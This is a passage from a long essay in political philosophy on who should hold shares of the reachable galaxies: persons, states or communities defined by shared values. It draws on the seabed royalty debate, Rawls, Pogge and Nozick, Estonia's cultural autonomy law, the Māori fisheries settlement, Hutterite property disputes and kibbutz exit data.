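The differences are larger at the extremes. If the 167 member states in the study shared $500 million, they would get:

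| Formula | Smallest payment | Largest payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $19 | $154 million |
| With minimum and maximum | $5,600 | $82 million |
| Square root | $13,600 | $39 million |

India would almost certainly receive the largest payment, but its $154 million would come to only about 11 cents per Indian.

The study ranks the square-root version as the fairest because it produces the least inequality on standard measures such as the Gini coefficient. But the study applies these measures to states, so a Gini coefficient of zero would require Tuvalu and India to receive the same amount. Each Tuvaluan would then get about 145,000 times as much as each Indian. The study thus starts from equal claims for persons but scores the result as if the claims belonged to states. The square root also favours people who live in small countries. Four countries with 10 million people each would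 together get twice as much as one country with 40 million people and the same income per head.

Under the original formula, raising η to 2 would cut the median state's share by 86 per cent, even though the change should help the poor. A few very poor countries would gain enormously at the expense of most others, including many that are far from rich.

The study also considers treating each state as one claimant, by replacing its population share with the number 1. It rejects this and similar changes, arguing that they would make no meaningful difference. That is hard to accept, because whether the formula counts states or persons matters far more than which version of it the Authority picks. India's income per head is about $2,500 and Tuvalu's about $8,000, so the original formula would give India some 460,000 times as much as Tuvalu. If each state counted once, India would get only about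 three times as much.

### One fund for everybody

A $500 million payout would come to about 6 cents for each person on Earth, less than it would cost to send. Even payments to governments may be tiny. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned an analysis of what six mines opening in the early 2030s would earn for states, and reports that the returns, after costs, would barely register in national accounts.

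The Finance Committee has therefore also considered putting the money into a common fund, either instead of the formula or alongside it. The current version, the Common Heritage Fund, could pay for training, sustainable development and other work meant to benefit people generally. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund* sets out a consultant's design, which covers how to govern the fund, separate "funding windows", payments under Article 82 and a phased start.

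With a fund, states don't have to agree on a percentage for every country, but somebody has to choose the projects. In July 2026 the committee discussed whether to distribute money directly or indirectly, and whether to set conditions on what recipient governments do with it. Without conditions, a government could spend money meant for its people on itself, but conditions could let officials in Jamaica overrule an elected government about what its people need.

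The committee had not settled on either method when it reported that month. When the Authority's Council discussed the report on 23 July, Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina asked to keep other sharing methods open, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2026* (2026) records. The Authority also had no money to share, because it had not approved any commercial mining contracts. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026) describes a split between members who want a pause until scientists know more and members who want mining to start. The United States has stayed outside the Convention and licenses seabed mining itself, as JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) explains.

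More than 40 years after states agreed that the deep seabed should benefit everybody, nobody has received a royalty from it. States have had nothing to divide, so this doesn't prove that they can't share. But it does suggest that signing a general promise to benefit mankind is much easier than agreeing on each state's percentage, and a treaty on galaxies that left the shares for later might stay unfinished for just as long.

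### The case for states

The best-known philosophical defence of letting separate societies control separate resources is John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Rawls asks which principles the representatives of different peoples would accept if they didn't know how large, rich or strong their own people was. He writes about peoples instead of states because states have traditionally had the power to go to war for gain and to treat their own populations as they like, and he denies peoples both powers. He thinks the representatives would accept a duty to help societies too poor to sustain decent institutions until those societies could manage their own affairs, but would not agree to keep equalising wealth after that.

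Rawls argues that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and very little on its resources. Japan became rich with few natural resources, while Argentina has had serious difficulties despite having many. Rawls also imagines two countries that begin equally rich. One saves and industrialises, and the other prefers a quieter, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls sees no justice in taxing the first country to raise the income of the second.

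This argument is about what societies make of the resources they have, so it doesn't settle who should receive galaxies that no society has touched. If resources hardly affect whether a society does well, states also have little reason to insist on holding the galaxies themselves. Rawls's defence of borders is more relevant. He says that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for looking after it and bears the loss from neglecting it. That is a good reason to have a holder, but the holder could be a person or a trust instead of a state.

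David Miller puts more weight on self-determination. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that the members of a nation should be able to decide together how to live, and should bear the consequences of their decisions. If a global body kept equalising resources, a nation that had conserved its forests would end up in the same position as one that had cut them down, and their choices would matter much less. Miller also doubts that there is a neutral way to compare resources, since whether a mountain is worth more as a mine or as a holy place depends on the culture of the people who live around it.

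Self-determination is the strongest reason to give states shares of the cosmic endowment. In the example, the 20 devout people in the middle state may want a society with its own schools, holidays and laws, not just somewhere to build temples. They could organise such a society more easily through a state than as separate owners of scattered galaxies. But Miller's case for territory rests largely on what a nation has built on its land and what the land has come to mean to it. No nation has that relationship with a distant galaxy. And the devout can govern themselves through the middle state only because most of its citizens happen to agree with them.

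Giving shares to states also has practical advantages. States have courts, tax offices and population registers, and some already license space launches. Dividing shares among persons would require identifying about 8 billion people, of whom roughly 800 million have no official proof of identity, by the World Bank's estimate. People would also need someone to represent them, and most live in a country with a functioning government that could do so.

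This supports using states as administrators, at least at first, but it doesn't show that they should hold title to the resources. The seabed rules already separate administration from title. The set of states also changes over time. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Only four of the original members were in Africa, so dividing resources among member states that year would have given most Africans nothing, except through the European governments that ruled them.

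### Beitz and Pogge

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz used Rawls's method to argue against national ownership of resources. Representatives who didn't know what resources their country had would worry that it had few. They would agree to share resources so that each society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its people's needs. Beitz thinks the case for sharing is stronger for resources than for talents, because a talent is part of the person who has it and taking its rewards may intrude on her, whereas an oil field isn't part of anyone. The case is stronger still for galaxies, since no society would have to give up anything it now relies on.

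Beitz also argues that because trade and investment make countries so dependent on one another, principles of justice should apply to the whole world and be judged by how the worst-off persons do. Payments between states would then be justified only as a practical way to reach those persons.

Rawls replies that resources seldom decide how a society fares. That is plausible for countries today, where skill and good institutions can make up for poor land. It would be less plausible if machines could do nearly all the work, because the supply of matter and energy would then limit what any society could have.

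Thomas Pogge objects to what happens inside states. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he points out that a group that overthrows a government can sell the country's oil and the buyers will legally own it, whereas thieves who break into a warehouse don't become the legal owners of the goods. Pogge calls this power the international resource privilege. It lets rulers pay for soldiers with the country's wealth and gives others a reason to attempt a coup.

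State shares of the cosmic endowment could make this much worse. If the 193 UN members split 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get about 100 million. That is 10,000 galaxies for every person in Tuvalu and one for every 14 or 15 people in India. Anyone who took over a very small state would control as many galaxies as India's government.

A defender of state shares could answer that the problem is bad governments, and that a trustee should hold a state's galaxies until its people can choose their rulers freely. This would help, but an outside body would have to decide which governments qualify, and many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that gave it that power.

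Pogge's remedy leaves states in control of resources. Under his Global Resources Dividend, governments would pay a small part of the value of any resources they used or sold into a fund for the world's poor. He suggests about 1 per cent of global income would be enough. He compares the poor to owners of preferred stock, who receive income from a company without helping to run it. The charge in Article 82 works in a similar way. The dividend would be a good remedy for poverty, but it would do little for a conserver who wants to keep certain galaxies untouched, since it would give her no say over them.

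### The example with states as holders

Suppose the three states divide the 1,000 galaxies equally, and the majority in each decides how to use its share. Builders are the majority in the large state, the devout in the middle one and conservers in the small one, so each group's aim gets 333 galaxies. That is 5.6 galaxies per person in the large state, 11.1 in the middle one and 33.3 in the small one.

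If states get shares in proportion to population, everyone's state receives 10 galaxies on her behalf. The large state has 600, the middle one 300 and the small one 100. A rule based on the square root of population, like the seabed formula with equal incomes, falls between these two:

| Rule | Builders | Conservers | Devout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal personal shares | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Equal state shares | 333 | 333 | 333 |
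| State shares by population | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| State shares by square root of population | 473 | 193 | 334 |

State shares by population and personal shares both allow 10 galaxies per head, but the results differ because 31 outvoted citizens have no control over the galaxies they bring to their states. Conservers lose the most, since the 18 in the large and middle states bring 180 galaxies to majorities with other aims, while those in the small state gain only the 30 that its three builders bring. A state could avoid this by giving each citizen her 10 galaxies, but that would make persons the holders again.

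Conservers do better with equal state shares than with personal ones. A conserver in the large state who cares only about how many galaxies stay untouched should prefer state shares, even though she will lose every vote at home. She would, however, depend on the seven conservers in the small state. If three of them became builders, builders would have a majority there and control 667 galaxies, and conservers would have none. With personal shares, the same three changes of mind would shift only 30 galaxies to builders.

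## Could groups defined by shared values hold shares?

In the example, state shares fail 31 people because borders don't follow what people want. An obvious fix is to give galaxies to the builders, the conservers and the devout as three groups instead. Under a headcount rule, which makes a group's share proportional to its membership, they get 500, 250 and 250 galaxies. Their members would own the same totals with equal personal shares.

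The community of conservers would own all 250 galaxies from the start, instead of each conserver owning 10 that she could lend to the cause. She would have whatever say the community's rules gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* distinguishes the rights that individuals have against their groups from the rights that groups have as groups. A community would need a right of the second kind to have an original entitlement, meaning a share that it receives directly rather than assembles from its members' property. Most of the well-known proposals that sound as if they support such entitlements only let people associate.

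### Who gets the islands?

The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world and fill it with people. Any of those people who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and leave for it. A world lasts only if none of its members can imagine a better one that would itself last. The other members of a world will want to keep a person only while they gain from her company, and she can leave for any world where she would get more, so each person ends up with roughly what she adds to her world.

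Real people can't create neighbours at will, and searching for a better community takes a lot of effort. Nozick's practical version is therefore a minimal state in which people can start whatever communities they like. A commune may share all its property, and a monastery may forbid things that the state may not forbid. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his reason for leaving this open, which is that human relationships are too complex for anyone to design an ideal society in advance.

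The communities in this scheme start with nothing and own what their members bring, buy or build, because for Nozick the basic rights belong to individuals. A church would get galaxies only if its members launched spacecraft early or bought the galaxies from people who did.

In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that many liberals want to give minorities special rights and then require them to treat their members liberally. Kukathas would instead give groups no special rights but let them run themselves illiberally, because people who dislike it can leave. How free they are to leave depends on what they can take with them. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) describe the result as communities that are sovereign on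 their own territory. That comes close to group ownership, but free association doesn't determine who should get territory that nobody holds yet.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answers that question in his Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends for a self-sustaining colony. Each colony writes a charter and governs itself. A weak central government, UniGov, stops colonies from attacking or polluting one another, and from broadcasting to people who don't want to hear. It also guarantees that anyone can leave, and it runs a neutral capital for people who don't want to live anywhere in particular.

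In Alexander's scheme the group comes first, so someone who can't find enough friends gets no island. He has no rule for how big the islands should be, and he doesn't need one, because there is always another empty island for the next group. The reachable universe, however, is finite. He also says that the scheme isn't a practical solution, partly because we lack an unsettled frontier. Galaxies would remove only that obstacle.

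Recent writers have applied similar ideas to the cosmos. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, claims that a version of Nozick's framework is now arguably the closest thing to a consensus among people who write about a good future with advanced AI. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, describes a future arranged in shells around the Earth. The inner shells serve "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, which need few resources and are tied to particular places. The outer shells serve "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, for which more resources are always better and their location doesn't matter.

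The essay uses a small bargaining model. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the fraction of distant ones. The two sides' utilities are

*U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)*

*U(exotic) = x + 100y*

If each side starts with half of everything, both have a utility of 50.5. If the side with mundane values takes everything nearby and the side with exotic values takes everything distant, both have a utility of 100. As with Forethought's split between the Milky Way and all the other galaxies, each side seems to give up almost nothing it values.

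This is an argument about trade, and none of its versions explains why a value should own anything to begin with. In one version, values are traders with initial endowments. In others, they fight, or a single ruler who holds both kinds of value divides the resources as he prefers. A value also can't sign a contract. The same person usually holds both kinds of value, so she could make the whole trade within her personal share. The essay puts the chance of something like this outcome at only about 5 per cent.

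Another essay, *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, proposes a patchwork of "bubbles", in each of which a group of people with the same aims decides what happens. Suppose three people share a flat, and two want red walls while one wants blue. Painting everything purple would please nobody, so the person who wants blue should get it in the third of the flat where she spends most of her time. The size of each bubble depends on the stakes of the individuals in it, so the original claims belong to individuals and the groups only organise them.

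Of all these proposals, Alexander's is the only one that clearly gives land to a group because it is a group.

### Why a group might need its own title

The best reason to let groups defined by shared values hold shares is that many of the things people care about belong to no state and are hard to divide among individuals. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members in nearly every country. If the 193 members of the United Nations divided the galaxies among themselves, the Church would get none, because the Holy See is only an observer. Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota* novels imagine giant nations that are even more dispersed. *Writing the Distant Future of Global Politics* (2018) explains that these nations have members on every street, and that even people who share a house can choose different laws and governments.

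Some ways of life also need shared resources. In *Rationalism, pluralism and freedom*, a review of the political theorist Jacob Levy's work on groups, Norton (2021) notes that people's individual aims may be social by nature or require pooled resources. A devout person with 10 galaxies could build as many temples as she likes, but she couldn't supply a congregation. *Personal Universes* (2019) would give each person a simulated universe shaped to their wishes, which she could fill with simulated worshippers. If she wanted to worship with her actual friends, they would have to choose the same place.

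Conservers have a similar problem. If their 250 galaxies are scattered among the builders' 500, they have the right number but no large region that stays as it was. They need a contiguous block, and a few owners in the middle can break it up by changing their minds about conserving.

Members of a value community could get much of the benefit of group ownership by pooling their personal shares. If the community itself owns the shares, the arrangement is more permanent, because neither members nor their heirs can withdraw their part. This is an advantage for a member who wants to conserve resources and worries that her grandchildren will want to build, though her grandchildren may disagree.

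### Who certifies a community?

If communities receive galaxies, somebody has to decide which groups count as communities. Alexander's wizard avoids judging anyone's beliefs by asking only whether a group is large enough. In the example, a minimum of 20 people would admit all three groups, while a minimum of 30 would admit only the builders and leave half the population with nothing. With 8 billion people and a minimum of one million, there could be up to 8,000 communities, but people whose aims were shared by fewer than a million would have to join a community they didn't believe in.

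An official who examined groups' beliefs to decide which could hold shares would have a great deal of power, since these decisions would determine what happens to millions of galaxies. Officials already disagree about such judgments when much less is at stake. The United States recognised the Church of Scientology as a tax-exempt religious organisation in 1993, but the Charity Commission for England and Wales refused to register it as a charity in 1999.

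The groups could also certify one another, but *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* finds a serious flaw in such a scheme. Suppose each group starts with a share of the total weight and passes some of it to the others it thinks deserving. If builders and conservers pass a tenth of their weight to the devout in every round, and the devout pass nothing back, builders and conservers have less than 1 per cent of their original weight after 44 rounds. The only stable result is that the devout have all the weight. Giving less weight to groups that recognise only themselves doesn't solve the problem, since two allied groups can recognise each other and nobody else.

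Estonia found a more workable method. Its 1925 law on cultural autonomy applied to Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority with at least 3,000 members. To form its own public body, a minority had to open a register and enrol at least half of its adult citizens, as counted in the census. Those enrolled then elected a cultural council, which could run schools in the minority's language and tax the people on the register. Public money still paid for much of the schooling. People enrolled voluntarily and could have their names removed.

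The country's roughly 18,000 Germans set up their council in 1925, and some 4,500 Jews followed in 1926. Both groups lived scattered among other Estonians, so no local government could have represented them. Most Russians and Swedes lived close together and could use ordinary local councils, and neither group set up a body under the law. The German and Jewish councils worked until 1940, when the Soviet Union occupied Estonia. By then most of the Germans had left for territory under German control.

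The state decided which minorities could form a body, and individuals decided whether to belong to one. This division of labour was sensible and needed no territory. But parliament could rely on familiar national categories that the census already counted, whereas no census counts people who want galaxies left untouched. The councils could govern schools and raise taxes, but they had little to divide. A community with an original entitlement would own something outsiders wanted, so people would have a much stronger reason to enrol insincerely.

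### How finely to sort people

Suppose 13 of the 25 devout people belong to one faith and 12 to another, and each faith regards the other's temples as worthless. If the register has a single entry for the devout and a majority decides, the 13 control all 250 galaxies and the other 12 get nothing they want. If each faith has its own entry, the larger gets 130 galaxies and the smaller gets 120.

Forethought shows why trade wouldn't repair the first arrangement. People with similar-sounding values can be the worst trading partners. In its example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. A register would probably put Annie and Bob in the same group. Yet each has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with the other, because nobody can worship two rival gods in one act.

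Conversely, people who think only pleasure matters and people who mainly value wisdom might be content to share a society whose members are both blissful and wise. A register based on philosophical labels would separate them for no good reason. The register should instead group people who could use the same galaxies without much loss to anyone, which requires knowing what they would do with them.

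Finer distinctions protect more people, but there is no natural place to stop. The 13 might disagree about whether to allow music. A register that followed every disagreement would eventually list 8 billion communities with one member each, which is personal shares under another name. (If every community gets an equal share, each new distinction also creates a reason to split.)

### People with several communities, or none

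Most people care about more than one thing. Suppose that 10 of the 25 devout also want to leave some galaxies untouched, because they regard them as God's work. A headcount rule then gives different answers depending on how the register treats those ten:

| Treatment of the ten | Builders | Conservers | Devout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the devout only | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Half a member of each group | 500 | 300 | 200 |
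| Full members of both groups | 455 | 318 | 227 |

If the ten people count as full members of both groups, the builders lose 45 galaxies even though nobody has joined or left them. Each of the ten brings about 18 galaxies to the causes she supports, while everyone else brings 9. That is hard to defend, since caring about two things is no reason to give someone twice the share.

Half-memberships are fairer, but 50-50 is a guess, because one of the ten might care far more about worship than about wilderness. The fair solution is to let her divide her own weight. But then she is directing 10 galaxies of her own, and the communities hold only what people like her assign to them.

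People with no community are a bigger problem, because hardly anyone today has a settled view about what to do with galaxies. UniGov's capital takes in anyone who wants no other home, and a cosmic version could hold a share for everyone who doesn't enrol. But its residents would have no shared values to guide them, so they would have to vote on how to use their galaxies. That would make it something like a state, with outvoted minorities.

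### The Māori fisheries settlement

New Zealand spent twelve years deciding which Māori groups should hold a common asset. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the British Crown promised Māori undisturbed possession of their fisheries. In 1986 the government began issuing tradeable quota, which gives its owner the right to catch a certain amount of fish, and Māori objected that the government was handing out what belonged to them. Under an interim agreement in 1989, the government began transferring 10 per cent of the quota to a Māori commission. In the final settlement of 1992, it paid NZ$150 million towards buying half of Sealord, a large fishing company, and promised 20 per cent of the quota for any species it later brought into the quota system. In return, Māori gave up their claims to commercial fishing.

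The commission then had to divide the assets. Most people expected iwi, the tribes, to receive them, but iwi disagreed about how to split them. Those with long coastlines argued that the fish off a tribe's shore belonged to that tribe, while populous iwi wanted population to count for more.

Urban Māori organisations questioned whether iwi should hold the assets. By the 1990s more than four-fifths of Māori lived in towns and cities, many of them far from their tribal areas, and in the 1996 census around a quarter of people of Māori descent named no iwi. The Te Waipareira Trust in West Auckland provided services to Māori whatever their tribe. It and similar organisations argued that they did for their people what iwi had once done, and that they should receive part of the assets directly.

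In 1996 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that the scheme had to provide for urban Māori. The Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court, set that ruling aside in 1997 because the lower court had gone beyond the questions properly before it. It sent the case back to determine whether the assets had to go only to iwi or bodies representing iwi, and whether "iwi" meant only the traditional tribes. The High Court answered yes to both questions in 1998. The Court of Appeal agreed by a majority in 1999, and the Privy Council agreed in 2001.

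Parliament settled the formula in the Maori Fisheries Act 2004, when the assets were worth about NZ$750 million. Inshore quota follows coastline. For deepwater quota, the share of iwi *i* is

*sᵢ = 0.75pᵢ + 0.25cᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is its share of the total iwi population and *cᵢ* is its share of the relevant coastline. An iwi with 10 per cent of the population and 2 per cent of the coastline gets 8 per cent of the deepwater quota but only 2 per cent of the inshore quota. If its population and coastline shares are swapped, it gets 4 per cent of the deepwater quota and 10 per cent of the inshore quota. No community has a comparable geographic claim to other galaxies, so a version of this compromise for dividing them could use only population.

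The Act lists 57 iwi. To receive assets, an iwi needed a representative organisation with a membership register and regular elections open to every adult member. But the formula uses estimated populations, not registered members, so an iwi receives quota for people who may never have enrolled. Those people are in much the same position as the 31 outvoted citizens in the example. Urban organisations got no quota, but the Act put NZ$20 million, less than 3 per cent of the total, into a trust for education and training, intended largely for urban Māori. Urban Māori who know their iwi can also benefit through that iwi, so the figure understates what urban Māori received.

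Iwi were a well-justified choice because the tribes had owned and managed the fisheries before the Crown interfered, and the settlement compensated them for that loss. This justification does not extend to shares of other galaxies, since no group has lost any.

The case also makes value communities look easier to define than they are, because iwi membership is based on descent. A person may not know her iwi, but her ancestors won't change, and a genealogist can often identify them. A community of shared values has no such fixed test of membership, because people can stop holding those values.

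### Present or idealised values?

Shares could be based on what people value now or on their idealised values, meaning what they would value after learning more and thinking for a long time. Suppose 15 of the 25 conservers would become builders if they understood what life in a settled galaxy would be like. Conservers would get 250 galaxies under present values and 100 under idealised values, so using idealised values would take 150 galaxies away from people who sincerely object.

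Idealised values seem better informed, but someone has to choose how people reflect to reach them, including which arguments they hear and how far they may drift from their starting values. Whoever chooses this procedure may in effect decide how the resources are divided. *Stratified Utopia* adds that how much reflection people welcome depends on their values. A parent committed to protecting her family would resist any process that might dissolve that commitment, whereas someone who wants to maximise the good may be eager to find out what the good is. If everyone reflected for as long as they wished, these two people's values would change by very different amounts.

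People who trade on their present values can lose out if those values change, as the essay's bargaining model illustrates. Suppose people with mundane values trade away all distant resources, then come to care about them as much as the other side does. Their utility is now *(1 − x) + 100(1 − y)*, and what they kept gives them 1 out of a possible 101. If they had kept half of everything, they would have 50.5. Great wealth could cause such a shift, if it gives people the unlimited wants that Forethought expects.

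A group that holds title in its own name makes such mistakes harder to undo, because its galaxies stay committed to the old aim after its members have abandoned it. Ramsahoye worries about sealed communities of this kind, which outside ideas cannot reach and members cannot leave. A partial remedy would be to make communities renew their title every generation by asking people whether they still belong. The use of galaxies would then reflect people's current values, much as it would with personal shares.

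Renewal can't work everywhere, because ships can't report back from seven-eighths of the reachable volume. A community would have to settle its values before sending ships there, though it could reflect for a long time first and lose very few galaxies.

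## What can a person take when leaving a group?

A member of the conservers' community who comes to prefer building has little reason to stay. If the community lets her resign, whether she can then build anything depends on what she takes with her and who will accept her.

### Permission and means

Kukathas, who would let groups run themselves illiberally, rests his case on members being allowed to leave. He grants that leaving can mean very large losses but denies that this makes anyone less free. On this view, an executive whose firm offers her a fortune to stay is as free to resign as a clerk whose firm offers nothing. In his article *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he does require a wider society open to people who leave. He doesn't want a state to decide when the losses from leaving are too great, because a state with that power could interfere in every group.

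The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, learn to defer to others and marry young. By the time a woman might want to go, she may have children, no money of her own and little idea of how to live anywhere else. A boy from the same group has the same formal right to leave and a much better chance of using it. Okin also thought that many women would rather stay and be treated as equals than give up their families and everything familiar. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) similarly argues that leaving is likely to add financial and emotional distress to what vulnerable members already suffer.

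Nobody could remove every cost of leaving a group, so it helps to know which ones the group should answer for. Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) divides these costs into three kinds. Some are intrinsic, such as a Catholic no longer receiving the sacraments after leaving the Church. Associative costs arise because people may choose their company, so old friends may stop visiting. External costs are the rest, such as losing a job because the employer belongs to the church that the worker has left. The law can prevent external costs, or make somebody pay for them, without forcing anyone to share sacraments or meals with the person who left.

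Losing 10 galaxies looks like an external cost, since a court could return them without forcing the conservers to like her. The community could answer that she knew the rule when she joined. That is fair to say to an adult who had other choices, but it is a weak answer to someone born there.

### Persons, states and communities

If individuals own the shares, a person who leaves a group takes any galaxies she hasn't already sold, because the group never owned them.

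People who emigrate keep their private savings but normally get no share of what the state owns. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth roughly $350,000 per resident, but a Norwegian who moves to Brazil can't withdraw her share. States have sometimes charged people for leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began demanding that emigrants with degrees repay the cost of their education, which could come to several years' wages. It stopped enforcing the charge the next year under American pressure.

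Emigrants also need another state to admit them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but not the right to enter one that isn't their own. If states receive shares by population, the small state in the example holds 100 galaxies for its 10 people. If it admits one conserver from the large state and the shares stay fixed, it has 9.1 galaxies per person. If it admits all 18 conservers who live under other majorities, it has 3.6. The 18 would then live among people who agree with them, but their old states would keep the 180 galaxies received for them, so the number of galaxies left untouched would not increase.

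A value community can choose its own terms. Suppose the 25 conservers hold 250 galaxies as a group, and the community lets leavers take a full share, half a share or nothing:

| Rule | A leaver takes | Each remaining member's part after 1 exit | After 10 exits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full share | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half share | 5 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10.4 | 16.7 |

If a person who leaves a group takes their full share, the remaining members neither gain nor lose galaxies. If the person takes nothing, the remaining members have more after each departure, which gives them a motive to push people out.

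Under a headcount rule, the leaver has a strong claim to her 10 galaxies, since the community received them only because she was a member. Her claim is weaker if the community has already used some of its galaxies. If it has used half of its 250 galaxies on a project she voted for, 10 would be twice her share of what remains.

### Projects that need people to stay

Suppose the conservers want a reserve that works only if it contains at least 200 galaxies. With fully portable shares, five members can leave and the reserve still works with exactly 200, but a sixth departure would make it too small. Each of the 20 remaining members can then threaten to leave and ask for something in return for staying. Members who expect others to leave may also rush to leave first and take the galaxies they like best.

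Half shares make the reserve sturdier, since it would survive ten departures. The community could also give leavers galaxies from the edge of the reserve rather than the middle, or make them wait a few centuries. The wait would be a small burden to people who live for millions of years, but people who live for eighty would die before it ended.

Letting the community keep leavers' shares can endanger the reserve that the rule seems to protect, because people who would lose their shares by leaving stay and vote. If 13 of the 25 conservers become builders and leavers get nothing, the 13 have good reason to stay, outvote the other 12 and build on all 250 galaxies. If they could take their shares, they would probably leave with 130 galaxies, and the 12 who still wanted to conserve would keep 120. That is too few for the 200-galaxy reserve, but much better than none. A community could try to prevent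 such a takeover by stating its aim in founding rules that no majority can change. Churches have long done this, and courts have had to decide who gets the property when church members fall out.

### Hutterite colonies in court

The Hutterites are Christians who farm in colonies and own everything in common. A member usually works in a colony from childhood to death. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), former members of a Manitoba colony asked for their share of its assets. The colony had expelled them after they left the Hutterite faith for the Radio Church of God. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion and ruled that former members had no claim to a proportional share (Esau 2003, *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*). Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church can't make rules that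 in effect take this freedom away.

In 1992 the Court considered a second colony, Lakeside, and this time cancelled the expulsions because the colony hadn't properly warned the members that a meeting would consider expelling them. The colony then gave proper notice and expelled the same people again. A Manitoba court accepted the new expulsions and confirmed that the members would get nothing, even though they had lived there all their lives. Fair procedure protected their right to a hearing but didn't give them the means to leave. Esau notes that a person who leaves has only whatever skills happen to be useful outside, unless the colony chooses to make a gift.

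People who left in large numbers did better. In the 1990s a quarrel over a senior elder divided the roughly one hundred Hutterite colonies in Manitoba almost evenly, and some colonies split internally. After several years of lawsuits, the leaders of the two sides agreed to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to membership. Hutterite teaching gave departing members no stronger claim than it had in 1970, but half a church could keep everybody in court for years in a way that a few converts could not. A community that holds galaxies might likewise settle with a large faction but give nothing to people who leave alone.

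When a group splits, it can be hard to decide who has left. Under an old English rule that Canada inherited, if a church's documents don't settle the matter, its property belongs to whoever stays faithful to the doctrine the church held when it acquired the property. A single loyal member can therefore keep everything, so if 24 of the 25 conservers became builders, the remaining conserver would keep all 250 galaxies. Canadian judges have been reluctant to go that far. When most of a Quaker meeting in Ontario accepted a revised statement of discipline, a trial judge gave the building to the small group that rejected it. An appeal court reversed the decision in 1885 because nobody had proved that the majority had abandoned the essentials of the faith.

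Esau suggests that courts could presume a proportional division when a church splits, unless its documents specify another arrangement. He admits that they would still have to tell a genuine split from a few people changing religion. American courts often refuse to hear such disputes. Justia, a legal website, summarises a Hutterite case in which a trial judge ordered a receiver to collect a colony's assets and divide the proceeds among its members. The state's supreme court reversed the order because it would have drawn judges into a religious quarrel over leadership. When courts stay out, whoever already controls the property tends to keep it.

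### Who left the kibbutzim

The best data on forfeited shares come from Israel's kibbutzim, voluntary communities that traditionally owned all property together and paid every member an equal income. In 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim, with about 120,000 members. A member who left took none of the shared property. As the economist Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool".

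Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, argues that forfeiture made equal incomes possible. In his model, people join and hand over assets worth *K* each before they know how productive they will be. Half of them later turn out to earn *θH* and the other half earn the lower amount *θL*. If they share everything equally, each gets *K* plus the average of the two incomes. A productive member can leave and earn *θH*, but loses *K*. She stays if

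*K ≥ (θH − θL) / 2*

Suppose half the members of a kibbutz are productive and earn 10 each, and the rest earn 4, so the average is 7. If *K* is 4, staying is worth 11 to a productive member and leaving is worth 10, so she stays. If *K* is 2, staying is worth 9 and she leaves. The kibbutz could keep its productive members by giving up full equality and making staying worth 10 to each of them, which would leave 8 for each of the others.

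Now suppose she could take her share of the assets with her. Leaving would be worth 10 + *K* and staying 7 + *K*, so she would leave however rich the kibbutz was. Portable shares would have destroyed the insurance that people wanted when they joined, so a young person who didn't know how her life would turn out might agree to forfeit her share if she left.

Abramitzky studied who left kibbutzim using a sample of about 4 per cent of Israel's population, for whom officials had linked answers from the 1983 and 1995 censuses. More than a fifth of kibbutz members left over those twelve years. Members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. People in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled jobs over 9 points less likely. Once in the city, leavers earned more than similar people who had always lived there.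 *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, another of his papers, finds that even the less educated leavers were more able than their schooling suggested, judging by their later wages.

A separate dataset covers 184 kibbutzim. Their living standards had been similar until the mid-1980s, partly because they guaranteed one another's debts. Then a government anti-inflation programme left some with enormous debts, depending largely on when they had borrowed, and new rules ended the mutual guarantee. The resulting differences in wealth were mostly a matter of luck, which makes them a reasonable test of wealth's effects. Abramitzky found that when all the kibbutzim still shared incomes equally, fewer people left the richer ones. Each extra point on a four-point credit rating was associated with a 0.57 percentage point lower exit rate, after allowing for differences such as size and age. Support for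 socialist parties, his measure of ideology here, made no clear difference to exit. Ideology did help explain which kibbutzim later kept equal incomes, but wealth explained more.

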